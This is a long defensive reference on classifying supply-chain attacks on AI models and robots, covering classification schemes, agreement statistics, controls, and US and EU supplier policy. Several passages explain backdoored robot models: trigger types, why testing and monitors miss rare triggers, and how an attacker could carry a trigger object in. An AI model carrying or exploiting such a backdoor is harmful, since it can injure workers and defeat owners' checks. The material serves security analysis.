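A robot can run a backdoored model for months before the trigger appears. The attack reached the customer when the customer installed the altered file, but no data are missing and the robot has not malfunctioned. If the attacker's aim is unclear, the analyst has to write "Unknown" for the customer's asset. A reader could not tell this case from one in which attackers stole something that nobody has identified.

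The four columns also don't distinguish between types of trigger. A backdoor triggered by an everyday word could activate at any moment, while one that needs a rare object might never activate by accident. The owner should stop using the model in either case, but checking what the robots have already done is much more urgent if the trigger is an everyday word.

An analyst should record the kind of trigger, such as "object in view", and keep the exact trigger in a restricted file. Anyone who learned the exact trigger from a shared record could use it against robots that still run the compromised model.

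### What other schemes record

ENISA had already addressed some of this in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), published seven months before the supply-chain scheme. That report divides the assets of an AI system into six categories: data, models, actors, processes, tools and "artefacts" such as design documents. Trained models and model parameters have their own entries. The report also divides the life of an AI system into 12 stages, including transfer learning, which covers the fine-tuning that the warehouse's integrator did.

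The 2020 list contains 74 threats, including backdoors with triggers. In one of its examples, an attacker poisons the training data of a surveillance system so that it identifies anyone wearing a certain pattern as a policeman. The attacker can then wear a T-shirt with that pattern and carry a gun past the camera without raising an alarm.

Several of ENISA's threats overlap. Replacing a good model with a backdoored one could be classified as "model poisoning", which affects models and actors, "model backdoors", which affects processes, or "online system manipulation", which affects the model. Two careful analysts could therefore record different assets for the same file. The list includes safety, but ENISA says safety may be affected whenever someone compromises a system's integrity or availability. That applies to almost any tampering, so it does not distinguish an attack that causes a broken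 foot from one that causes a bad sales forecast. ENISA also acknowledges that it did not fully explore threats to cloud services and sensors, which matter a great deal to a robot.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University cybersecurity centre GCSCC, is better at showing where a compromise enters a chain. It divides the chain into five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure, the AI core (data, algorithm and model), deployment, and the connections to users and other systems. Its diagrams of backdoor attacks trace the compromise from the training data, ready-made model or fine-tuning stage to the organisation that uses the AI, where an input triggers the backdoor. The report also identifies 11 "grey zones" in which control or responsibility is unclear, such as outsourced data labelling and old devices that no longer get updates.

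Plexal and GCSCC, however, do not keep separate fields for the attack on the supplier and the attack on the customer. Their hardware layer covers processors, servers and firmware but not motors. The evidence behind the scheme is also limited. They report that 78 percent of survey participants, apparently 14 of 18 people, had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. That is enough to suggest which problems to include, but not to estimate how common they are.

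MITRE ATLAS, the counterpart of ATT&CK for attacks on AI, assigns codes to individual techniques. Plexal and GCSCC use AML.T0020 for poisoning training data, AML.T0018 for manipulating a model and AML.T0058 for publishing a poisoned one. ENISA's 2021 list has no such entries, so these codes are worth noting beside its columns. But a technique code does not identify the supplier or the customer. AML.T0058 could apply to a malicious publisher, a thief with the publisher's password or a stranger using a similar name.

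The model by Surve and colleagues is the only one of the four designed for robots. It divides a humanoid into seven layers:

1. Physical parts
2. Sensing and perception
3. Data processing, including the fast control loops
4. Middleware, which passes messages between programs
5. Decision-making
6. Applications
7. The social interface, through which people and the robot communicate

The researchers assigned 39 attacks and 35 defences to these layers. They also describe how a fault can spread from one layer to another, such as when altered firmware distorts the robot's estimate of its own position and leads the decision-making layer to choose a bad action. The effects they list are often physical. In one experiment, slight delays in the processor made a small research humanoid miss its balance corrections and fall. Other entries come from drones, cars or factory arms, so their effect on a humanoid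 is an inference.

The seven layers group attacks by where they act, not by who supplied the part, so supply-chain attacks are scattered across the model. Malicious updates are under decision-making, while tampering with the system that builds the updates is under applications. The TrojanRobot experiment appears as both model poisoning and a supply-chain threat, so a count of entries would include it twice.

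The replaced picking model shows how much the four records differ. These classifications are this reference's own.

| Scheme | Likely entry for the replaced model | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA, 2020 | Model poisoning, at the transfer-learning stage | The theft of the fine-tuner's password, and who supplied whom |
| Plexal and GCSCC | AI core, entering through a ready-made model | The customer's asset |
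| MITRE ATLAS | Publish Poisoned Models | Who supplied whom |
| Surve and colleagues | Decision-making layer, trojaned pretrained model | The fine-tuner and the integrator |

### An extended record

None of these schemes can replace the four columns, because none separates the two attacks. It is better to keep the columns and add the missing facts beside them. The record below is original to this report, and nobody has yet tested it on a set of real cases.

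| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| The four original parts | Entries from ENISA's 2021 lists, or "Unknown" |
| Origin | Break-in at the supplier, the supplier itself, attacker posing as a supplier, unintended flaw, or unknown |
| Use | Yes, only demonstrated by researchers, no known case, or unknown |
| Link in the chain | Incident number, supplier, customer, and position in the chain |
| Robot layer | Hardware, firmware, operating system and ROS 2, AI model, or cloud and app |
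| Physical effect | None, unsafe movement without harm, damage, injury, death, or unknown |
| Activation condition | Always active, phrase, object in view, other event, remote command, or unknown |

Origin and use mean the same as in the earlier grid. The robot layer is the one the attacker changed. An altered navigation program therefore belongs under "operating system and ROS 2" even if it arrived through the cloud, because the supplier's asset already shows that the attacker used the update process. These five layers are less detailed than those of Surve and colleagues, but they match the parts a robot's owner buys from different suppliers.

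The analyst uses the "physical effect" field to record only what happened. If the field covered everything that could happen, almost every case involving a large robot would be marked "death". The analyst also records crashes in researchers' tests, and the "use" field distinguishes them from accidents at customers' sites.

### The falling box, classified both ways

Suppose that, in the stolen-account case, the integrator installed the replacement picking model at the warehouse. Three weeks later, someone left the trigger object beside a shelf, and a robot arm dropped a box that broke a worker's foot.

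With the fine-tuner as the supplier and the warehouse as the customer, the case takes one row in the original scheme:

| Technique against supplier | Supplier asset | Technique against customer | Customer asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | Configurations, code | Trusted relationship, malware infection | Software |

Exactly the same row could describe an attacker who stole a password and altered an accounting program. The extended record has an entry for each link:

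| Field | Fine-tuner to integrator | Integrator to warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Technique against supplier | Social engineering | Malware infection |
| Supplier asset | Configurations, code | Software libraries |
| Technique against customer | Trusted relationship, malware infection | Trusted relationship, malware infection |
| Customer asset | Software | Software |
| Origin | Break-in at the supplier | Break-in at the supplier |
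| Use | Yes | Yes |
| Link in the chain | Incident 1, first of two | Incident 1, second of two |
| Robot layer | AI model | AI model |
| Physical effect | None | Injury |
| Activation condition | Object in view | Object in view |

A safety manager searching for injuries would now find the case. The integrator's other customers could also see that they need to check their AI models, and that a robot may still have the backdoor even if it has behaved well for three weeks.

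### Keeping the results comparable

Extra fields can undermine the comparability that Lella expected from reusing the scheme, because each analyst may add different ones. Ten fields also take longer to complete than four and give analysts more to disagree about.

Anyone can ignore the six new fields, because the original four columns are intact, but the links must also be reduced to a single row. To do this, an analyst takes the supplier's two columns from the first link and the customer's two from the last, which is in effect what ENISA did with Kaseya. For the falling box, this produces the single row above. If the first supplier was itself the attacker, the analyst starts from the first link that passes the 2021 test.

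Before comparing percentages with the 24 incidents, the analyst still has to remove the cases that fail the 2021 test.

A study can cite ENISA's scheme and still produce results that aren't comparable with ENISA's. *Contrasting global approaches for identifying and managing cybersecurity risks in supply chains* describes the scheme, then compares national guidance under four headings of its own: ownership, risk, service and "End-2-End". These headings suit a study of guidance, but the results can't be added to ENISA's incident counts.

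On balance, the extra fields are worth having for robots. The owner usually knows whether a machine hurt someone, so that field is easy to fill in, and it matters more than most of the others. The activation condition will often be unknown, but if the record says so, the next investigator will know that a few normal test runs may prove nothing.

### Checking that two analysts agree

A scheme makes cases comparable only if different people use it the same way. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that sorting their sources required interpretive judgement, and they put many sources in more than one category. Mistakes are also easy to make. In a case study about a compromised connection to an outside service, Plexal and GCSCC write that the weakness is not in the model or data, yet they label the case "Model Poisoning" using a list from OWASP, a software-security non-profit.

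To test a scheme, two analysts should classify the same cases from the same documents without discussing them. Suppose that they judge whether 20 invented cases count as supply-chain attacks under the 2021 test:

| | B: counts | B: does not count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: counts** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **A: does not count** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | 12 | 8 | 20 |

They agree on 16 of the 20 cases, or 80 percent. But two people who each said "counts" 12 times at random would also agree on many cases. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

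```
raw agreement    = (10 + 6) / 20                      = 0.80
chance agreement = (12/20 x 12/20) + (8/20 x 8/20)    = 0.52
kappa            = (0.80 - 0.52) / (1 - 0.52)         = 0.58
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. These analysts achieved 58 percent of the possible improvement over chance, which is moderate agreement but too low to rely on small differences between categories. The figure is also very uncertain because there were only 20 cases. If analyst B changed one answer to match A's, kappa would rise to 0.68.

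Kappa can look strange when nearly all the cases have the same answer, as they probably would for "injury". Suppose each analyst finds no injury in 18 of 20 cases, and they again agree on 16, all of them cases without injury. Chance agreement is then 82 percent, and kappa falls to about -0.11 even though raw agreement is still 80 percent. Anyone who publishes a kappa should therefore include the table it was calculated from.

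The analysts should run the test separately for each field. If a field allows several entries, they can treat each entry as a yes-or-no question, such as whether "code" applies. They should then discuss the cases they disagreed on. If all four disagreements in the first example involved a malicious supplier, the instructions probably need a clearer rule about such suppliers. After changing the rule, the analysts need to test it on new cases, because they will remember their decisions on the old ones.

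## Choosing controls and deciding when to exclude a supplier

Once two analysts agree on a record, the companies named in it can use the entries to decide what to change. In the falling-box case, the fine-tuner has to protect its staff accounts and published models, while the integrator and the warehouse have to check more carefully what they accept.

At the end of its 2021 report, ENISA advises customers to document their suppliers, identify the ones they could not do without, and write security duties into contracts. It advises suppliers to protect the systems they use to design and build products, track where their code comes from, and test patches before releasing them. The advice does not mention AI models or machines that can hit people, so the table below adds both. The matching of controls to ENISA's scheme is original to this report.

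| Control | ENISA's 2021 advice | Part of the record | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of software and models | Customers list their assets; suppliers record the origin of code and components | Supplier asset | Long searches for the robots that run a bad version | Compromises that nobody has discovered |
| Contract terms and audit rights | Customers set duties, audit suppliers and agree rules for subcontractors | Technique against supplier | Some careless security, and silence after a break-in | Suppliers that lie, and authors who have no contract |
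| Verified updates | Customers take patches only from legitimate sources and test them; suppliers deliver them securely | Technique against customer | Files that someone altered after signing | Harmful files that the supplier signed |
| Separate networks | Suppliers separate their working environments | Technique against customer, customer asset | Spread to office computers, and unapproved connections | Attacks through approved connections or Bluetooth |
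| Independent limits on force and speed | None | Physical effect | Many hard or fast collisions, whatever the AI model orders | Dropped loads and stolen data |
| Rollback | Customers prepare rollback, backups and restoration | Customer asset | Long stoppages after a bad update | Stolen keys, and compromises present from the start |

### Inventories and contracts

A software bill of materials lists every package in a product and its version. A robot maker that had one during the TeamPCP attacks could have searched it for the compromised versions of LiteLLM instead of examining each machine.

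An inventory of models should list each model's name, publisher, base model, any adapters or separate vision modules, and download date. It should also include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. If the fine-tuner's copy of the picking model and the warehouse's copy have different hashes, they are different files, even if they have the same name and version number. Matching hashes show only that both firms have the same file, which may still contain a backdoor.

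The warehouse can use contracts to influence suppliers it doesn't deal with directly. ENISA advises customers to agree rules for subcontracting and to consider requirements that each supplier passes on to its own suppliers. The warehouse could require the robot maker to impose the same duties on the camera maker. This doesn't work where there is no contract. For example, a volunteer who maintains a ROS 2 package has no duty to let the robot maker audit it, and a developer who gives away a base model rarely promises anything about it.

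Suppliers often can't or won't say how attackers got in, so the most useful contract clause may be one that requires them to keep build, signing and login records for a fixed period and to share the relevant ones after an incident. ENISA recommends agreed procedures for handling and reporting incidents, but the requirement to keep particular records is this report's addition. Keeping them will cost money, and ENISA acknowledges that suppliers can't always provide both the better security and the low prices that customers want.

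### Signatures, trial periods and rollback

As with firmware, a valid signature on a model shows who released the file and that it is unchanged, but not that it is harmless. In the stolen-account case, a signature would have exposed the replaced picking model if the fine-tuner had kept its signing key somewhere the stolen password didn't give access to. In the malicious-publisher case, the company would have signed the bad model itself, so every customer's check would have succeeded.

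ENISA also points to SLSA, a framework that Google introduced in June 2021 to protect software on its way from source code to user. Under SLSA, the build system can produce a signed statement of how it built a file and from which source code. A customer can then reject a file that came from the wrong build server, even if the file has a valid signature. But if harmful code was already in the source, the statement will be accurate and the file will still be harmful.

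Testing updates before installing them, as ENISA advises, gives the owner another chance to notice a problem. The warehouse could install each update on one robot for a week, then on five more, then on the other 34. In the invented attack on the update service, this would have limited the first day's damage to one robot instead of 40. Testing also delays genuine security fixes, so an urgent fix needs a shorter trial. Neither the normal trial nor the shorter one would catch a hidden program that waits a month before acting.

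Rollback returns a robot to an earlier version. The owner needs a copy known to be clean, and there may not be one if the backdoor came with the robot. Rollback also conflicts with the need for robots to refuse old signed versions with known flaws. One solution is to let robots go back only to versions on a short approved list, and to remove a version from the list when someone finds a serious flaw in it.

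### Separate networks

The warehouse can put its robots on a separate network, with no route to the office computers, and allow them to contact only approved servers. Restricting outgoing connections matters because the remote-access service in the Unitree Go1 opened its tunnel from inside the building. An approved list limited to the servers the robot needed for its work would have blocked the tunnel.

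An attack through the robot maker's cloud would still get in, because that connection has to be on the list. The Bluetooth attacks on Unitree's robots did not need the building's network at all. A robot whose AI model runs in the cloud cannot work without its connection, so its owner has to accept that risk or choose a model that runs on the robot.

### Limits that do not depend on the AI model

A safety controller is a small separate computer that stops or slows a machine when it moves too fast, pushes too hard or gets too close to a person. It uses its own sensors and works the same way whatever caused the AI model to command a movement, so it can limit the harm from a backdoor that nobody has found.

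Lower speed helps a great deal because the energy of a moving robot depends on the square of its speed. For a robot that weighs 100 kg:

```
energy = 1/2 x mass x speed^2

at 1.5 metres per second: 1/2 x 100 x 1.5^2 = 112.5 joules
at 0.5 metres per second: 1/2 x 100 x 0.5^2 =  12.5 joules
```

Cutting a robot's speed to a third cuts its kinetic energy to a ninth. But a slow robot can still crush someone against a wall, so force needs its own limit.

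An attacker must not be able to change the robot's speed limit. In the invented update attack, six robots lost their speed limit because the maker's update could switch it off. If a safety controller enforced the limit and only a technician standing at the robot could change that controller, a remote attacker could not switch the limit off, but the maker would have to send someone to fix any flaws in the controller. The controller's supplier could also be compromised, so buying the controller and the main computer from different firms prevents one compromised vendor from controlling both.

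In the falling-box case, the arm injured the worker's foot by opening its gripper in the wrong place. Opening the gripper is a normal action, and the arm did not move too fast or push too hard, so force and speed limits would not have prevented the injury. The warehouse would need another precaution, such as keeping people away from raised loads or fitting a gripper that cannot open unless the box is resting on something.

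### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose the integrator tests the picking model 300 times and the robot never drops a box. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be slightly less than 5 percent. The integrator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent under the conditions of the test.

```
chance of no failures in n trials = (1 - failure rate)^n

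failure rate 1%, 300 trials:  0.99^300           = 0.049
95% upper limit:              1 - 0.05^(1/300)   = 0.0099, or 0.99%
quick approximation:          3 / 300            = 0.01, or 1%
```

A run of 300 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate just under 1 percent. At a warehouse where 40 robots each make 500 picks a day, that rate would mean almost 200 dropped boxes a day. The integrator would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.1 percent. The trials also have to be independent and resemble the real work, so 300 attempts at picking up the same box under the same lamp provide much weaker evidence.

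The result provides no evidence about a trigger that never appeared in the trials. A well-made backdoored model would be about as likely to pass as a clean one, so if the integrator estimated a 2 percent chance of a backdoor before the test, it should keep that estimate afterwards.

More trials help only if the trigger turns up by chance. Suppose it is an ordinary object that appears in one pick out of 10,000:

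```
chance that 300 trials include it:  1 - 0.9999^300   = 3%
appearances in a working day:       20,000 / 10,000  = 2
```

The test would probably miss the trigger, which would then appear in the warehouse about twice a day. An attacker could also choose an object that never normally appears in a warehouse and have someone carry it in. No number of ordinary trials would reveal that trigger. The integrator can deliberately put unusual objects in front of the camera, but each test covers only the objects and positions tried. Tools that monitor the model while it runs can also miss attacks.

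### Hidden functions in hardware

Testers can see even less of hardware, which has the same problem. ENISA therefore warns that common certifications and standard penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, cannot find every hidden function.

Testing can miss a hidden function partly because there are too many possible inputs to try. For example, a chip could give full access to anyone who sends it one particular 64-bit number. A tester trying a billion numbers every second would need about 585 years to try all of the roughly 18 billion billion possibilities, and would also have to know where to send them. Examining the circuits under a microscope can find some changes, but it usually destroys the chip, and the chip in the next robot may be different. Certification can also miss a hidden function, because it often concentrates on documented features and on how the company works.

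Some risks remain however carefully customers and suppliers behave, so ENISA concludes that "action may be needed at the national or even European level." It suggests that national authorities could assess supply chains with known hostile actors in mind, then decide on rules for buying from certain suppliers. ENISA did not recommend excluding any country, but it accepted in 2021 that a government might have to judge a supplier by something other than tests of its products.

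### What the US decided in July 2026

The United States has since made such a decision about robots. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to authorise most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the country, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The FCC's notice (2026) covers robots produced in any foreign country, including new humanoids from Germany or Japan, though the decision is often described as a ban on Chinese humanoids.

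The decision has several limits, which the FCC (2026) sets out in a fact sheet:

- It applies to new models. Shops may go on importing and selling models that the FCC had already authorised.
- Owners may keep using robots that they have already bought.
- It does not affect purchases by the federal government.
- A producer can apply for a Conditional Approval, which exempts a device if the Department of War finds that it does not pose an unacceptable risk.

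The FCC's definition includes autonomous mobile robots, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, so the rule isn't limited to robots with legs and could well cover a wheeled warehouse robot with an arm. Humanoid.guide's *US restrictions target Chinese humanoid robots over security* reports that the rule applies to any device that misses a threshold for US content, so whether a robot counts as foreign depends on more than where it is made. A robot that meets the threshold could presumably still contain some foreign parts.

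Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes the rule as neutral between countries on its face but widely understood to target China. The House of Representatives passed a separate defence bill on July 22 that would stop the Department of Defense from buying humanoids produced by foreign adversaries, as Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* explains.

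The FCC updated the list because the law required it to, following a determination by a group of government agencies that the White House had convened. It did not investigate the robots itself. The agencies argued that attackers could manipulate a networked robot's data and movements, use it to watch Americans or take control of it remotely. Earlier research on Unitree's robots makes these claims credible. But the passages the FCC quotes describe what such robots could do and do not identify a backdoor in any particular product. An analyst should therefore not use a robot's listing as evidence for the "origin" or "use" field of its record.

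Because the rule applies only to new models, an authorised robot with a known flaw may stay on sale, while its maker would need a special exemption to sell a new foreign-made model without the flaw.

### The EU's assessment of connected vehicles

The EU has not published a comparable assessment of robots, but it has published one of similar machines. *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) is a risk assessment of cars, vans, trucks and buses that connect to the internet or drive themselves. The NIS Cooperation Group, a body of member states that works with the European Commission and ENISA, completed it on January 30, 2026. National experts identified 107 risks and rated the impact and likelihood of each. They rated fourteen as "critical" in impact and "medium" in likelihood, the highest combination that occurred.

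Several of the 14 scenarios would apply to robots almost unchanged. In one, an attacker puts a backdoor into a widely used open-source library. In another, an attacker tampers with a remote update. In a third, a hostile state changes the driving software during training so that the vehicle misbehaves in a certain situation or after a certain command. This is similar to the model backdoors that researchers have demonstrated in robot arms. In two more, a state forces a vehicle maker or one of its main component suppliers to hide something harmful in its products.

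The NIS Cooperation Group found that existing vehicle rules address many of the top risks if manufacturers apply them properly. Before a new type of vehicle goes on sale, its manufacturer must show that it manages cyber risks and delivers updates securely. But the manufacturer itself checks what an update contains, so the rules can stop an outsider from tampering with an update but not the manufacturer from sending a malicious one.

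Manufacturers already have the access that such an attack would need. In 2022, a tractor company remotely disabled machines stolen in Ukraine, and several car makers offer to immobilise stolen cars. Those capabilities are public, but in 2025 a European bus operator found an undisclosed function that let the manufacturer stop a bus or make it unusable.

The evidence that this access exists is stronger than the evidence that anyone has abused it. The group knew of no recorded attack directly on the AI in a vehicle, although it says such an attack would be hard to prove. It considers abuse by an ordinary manufacturer unlikely, because the company would ruin its reputation and face legal action, but it has less confidence in a supplier that a government or army could coerce. It calls that danger a "black swan", which fits poorly with a "medium" likelihood. The ratings are experts' judgements,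 not measured frequencies, so they are better for deciding what to examine first than for estimating how often something will happen.

A robot assessment could copy the vehicle study's method and most of its headings. The study groups risks by decision-making, vehicle control, communications, sensors, charging and cloud systems, which correspond closely to the parts of a robot. It also emphasizes control systems that can receive remote updates, which is useful for robots because a motor drive that accepts new firmware over the internet gives its supplier far more power than one that doesn't.

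It is less clear whether robots qualify for such a study. Under the EU's NIS2 directive (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), the authorities are to consider how much important organisations rely on a product, whether it performs critical functions, and whether there are alternatives. Robots probably meet the first two criteria less well than cars for now. But alternatives may be scarcer for robots, because most of the key companies in the humanoid-component supply chain are in China.

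Until then, the most relevant document may be the NIS Cooperation Group's *EU ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox* (2026), a non-binding general framework for assessing suppliers of digital technology. The European Commission (2026) lists two accompanying assessments, one on vehicles and one on detection equipment.

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main effect on robots |
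|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive | In force, through national laws | Companies in listed sectors must manage cyber risks and report significant incidents |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Partly applies | Makers must report certain vulnerabilities and incidents; most other duties start in December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Not yet, under the start date of January 20, 2027 set in the 2023 text | The older Machinery Directive still applies |
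| Revision of the Cybersecurity Act | A proposal | None |

NIS2 applies to organisations, not products. The NIS Cooperation Group lists manufacturing, transport, telecoms and energy among the sectors it covers. Most medium-sized and large robot makers fall under NIS2 as manufacturers of machinery. Whether the warehouse does depends on its size and what it stores, since NIS2 covers large food wholesalers but excludes many other warehouses. Covered companies must consider the security of their direct suppliers, so a covered warehouse would have a legal reason to ask for the contract terms described above.

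The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital parts. Most road vehicles are exempt because they have their own cybersecurity rules, but robots have no general exemption. Telecompaper's *EU publishes guidance on new cybersecurity rules for connected devices* dates the first duties on vulnerabilities to September 2026 and the rest to December 2027. The first duties mainly concern reporting. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. It must also report severe incidents, including a break-in that could put malicious code into the product.

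The "use" field helps a robot maker judge whether it must report a flaw as actively exploited. A flaw marked "only demonstrated by researchers" does not normally trigger that duty, but one marked "yes" probably does. The maker may also have to report an intruder on its build server, even before any customer has installed a bad update.

The Machinery Regulation will require makers to protect safety-related controls against accidental or deliberate tampering. AI-specific requirements may follow, because the Commission can add health and safety rules for high-risk AI through the same regulation under a deal that Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* dates to May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that the Council adopted the deal on June 29. The Commission's power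 to add rules does not itself create a duty for robot makers.

The revision of the Cybersecurity Act would go furthest, but it is still before the legislature. Under the January 2026 proposal, the Commission could designate foreign countries as cybersecurity concerns and classify suppliers under their control as "high-risk". Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains that these suppliers would lose access to EU funding and public contracts, and that companies in critical sectors might have to remove equipment they had bought legally. Several governments doubted that the EU had the authority to do this, because national security is a matter for each member state.

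At the end of November, EU governments dropped the plan to designate countries. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) cites Politico's report that they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Their position would keep the power to restrict individual companies and remove dangerous equipment. It is not yet law, so it doesn't require robot owners to remove anything.

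### The dispute over excluding countries

The case for judging suppliers by country starts from the limits of testing. If nobody can rule out a hidden function in a chip, a clean test report is not enough to decide whether to trust the chip's maker. Remote updates make the report even less useful, because they can change a robot's software after it passes every test. Even an honest supplier may later get an order from its government, and its record of good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would respond.

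Supporters also object to leaving high-risk adversaries unnamed. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the governments' retreat and, according to Kitson, suggested that the EU could lose influence if it does not name them. A rule about countries also has a practical advantage, because authorities that must make a separate case against each company can fall behind when a company changes its name or sells through another firm.

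The main objection to excluding suppliers by country is the lack of proof about particular products. Nobody has published evidence that the Chinese government requested or used the Go1's undisclosed remote access. A rule covering the whole country would also hurt companies that had nothing to do with the Go1. In *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs*, Liu (2026) quotes a Chinese trade body's demand that the EU treat technologies neutrally and judge them by performance. The trade body has an obvious interest, and performance tests cannot find every hidden function. Still, a supplier has no way to clear itself if it is judged only by its country.

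Non-Chinese suppliers have similar weaknesses. American, European and Japanese brands are among the car makers that offer remote immobilisation. SolarWinds, Codecov, Kaseya and Verkada are American companies, so excluding Chinese suppliers would not have prevented the attacks on them. The window-cleaning robot that accepted unsigned test data came from HOBOT, a Taiwanese firm. These cases show that other makers' products have flaws, but not that they have as many. Researchers have published much more about Unitree than about its Western rivals, and without comparable tests nobody can say whose humanoids are safest. Comparing flaws also matters less when the concern is coercion, because a flaw that any criminal can exploit is a different problem from a company that must obey a hostile government.

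Replacement costs are the other large objection, and the best evidence comes from mobile networks. The Commission proposed that operators remove high-risk components from key parts of their networks within 36 months. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) points out that they would have to pay for integration and testing as well as the new equipment. The heads of 17 European operators warned that this could take money away from new networks and disrupt service, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Operators have a reason to stress the cost because they would pay it, but governments seem to take the point seriously. According to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, governments want the deadline to depend on the level of risk and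 the available alternatives.

On balance, the supplier's country is a reasonable factor but a poor rule by itself. It matters most when the supplier keeps control over the robot after the sale and a government could force it to use that control. A supplier can keep control through remote updates to a motor drive or a cloud service that sends movement commands, but not through a ball screw, which has no electronics. Banning everything from China would mean removing Chinese ball screws at great expense, while leaving in place a badly protected cloud service from an allied country.

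### Deciding about one supplier

A robot owner can't wait for governments to settle the dispute. The table, which is original to this reference, gives a starting point for each kind of record. It applies once the owner has contained any immediate danger to people.

| What the record shows | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Break-in at the supplier, which explains it and fixes the cause | Keep the supplier, replace any exposed keys and check the fix |
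| Break-in at the supplier, which refuses to explain it | Stop its updates and set a deadline, then look for a replacement |
| The supplier itself hid the access on purpose | Exclude it from every part that can move the robot, record people or receive updates |
| An attacker posed as the supplier | Keep the real supplier and change how the company checks downloads |
| An unintended flaw, fixed promptly | Keep the supplier and install the fix |
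| An unintended flaw that the supplier leaves open | Isolate the part, then replace it |
| Unknown | Isolate the part until better evidence arrives |

When a supplier has no recorded incidents, the owner can ask whether the supplier can change the part remotely, what damage the part could do at worst, and whether a control that the supplier can't alter would limit that damage. Suppose the warehouse is considering a motor drive from a firm that a foreign government could coerce. If the drive accepts updates only through a cable and a separate safety controller limits its speed and force, the warehouse might accept it. If the firm insists on a permanent internet connection, the warehouse should probably buy another drive, even though nobody has found anything wrong with this one.

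The warehouse's cameras have an undocumented password of unknown origin, so they belong in the last row of the table. They don't need to connect to anything outside the building, so the warehouse can block their outside connections at once and keep working. It can then give the camera maker a month to produce its record of changes. If the robot maker supports another brand of camera, replacing the 40 cameras is a much smaller job than replacing the 40 robots.

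Excluding a supplier is easier if the buyer already uses more than one. The NIS Cooperation Group recommends that member states promote buying from multiple suppliers for vehicles. If the warehouse had 20 robots from each of two makers, a bad update from one would stop only half the fleet. But the warehouse would also have two makers to audit, and both might use the same ROS 2 package or the same base model. It should compare the makers' inventories before paying for a second supplier.
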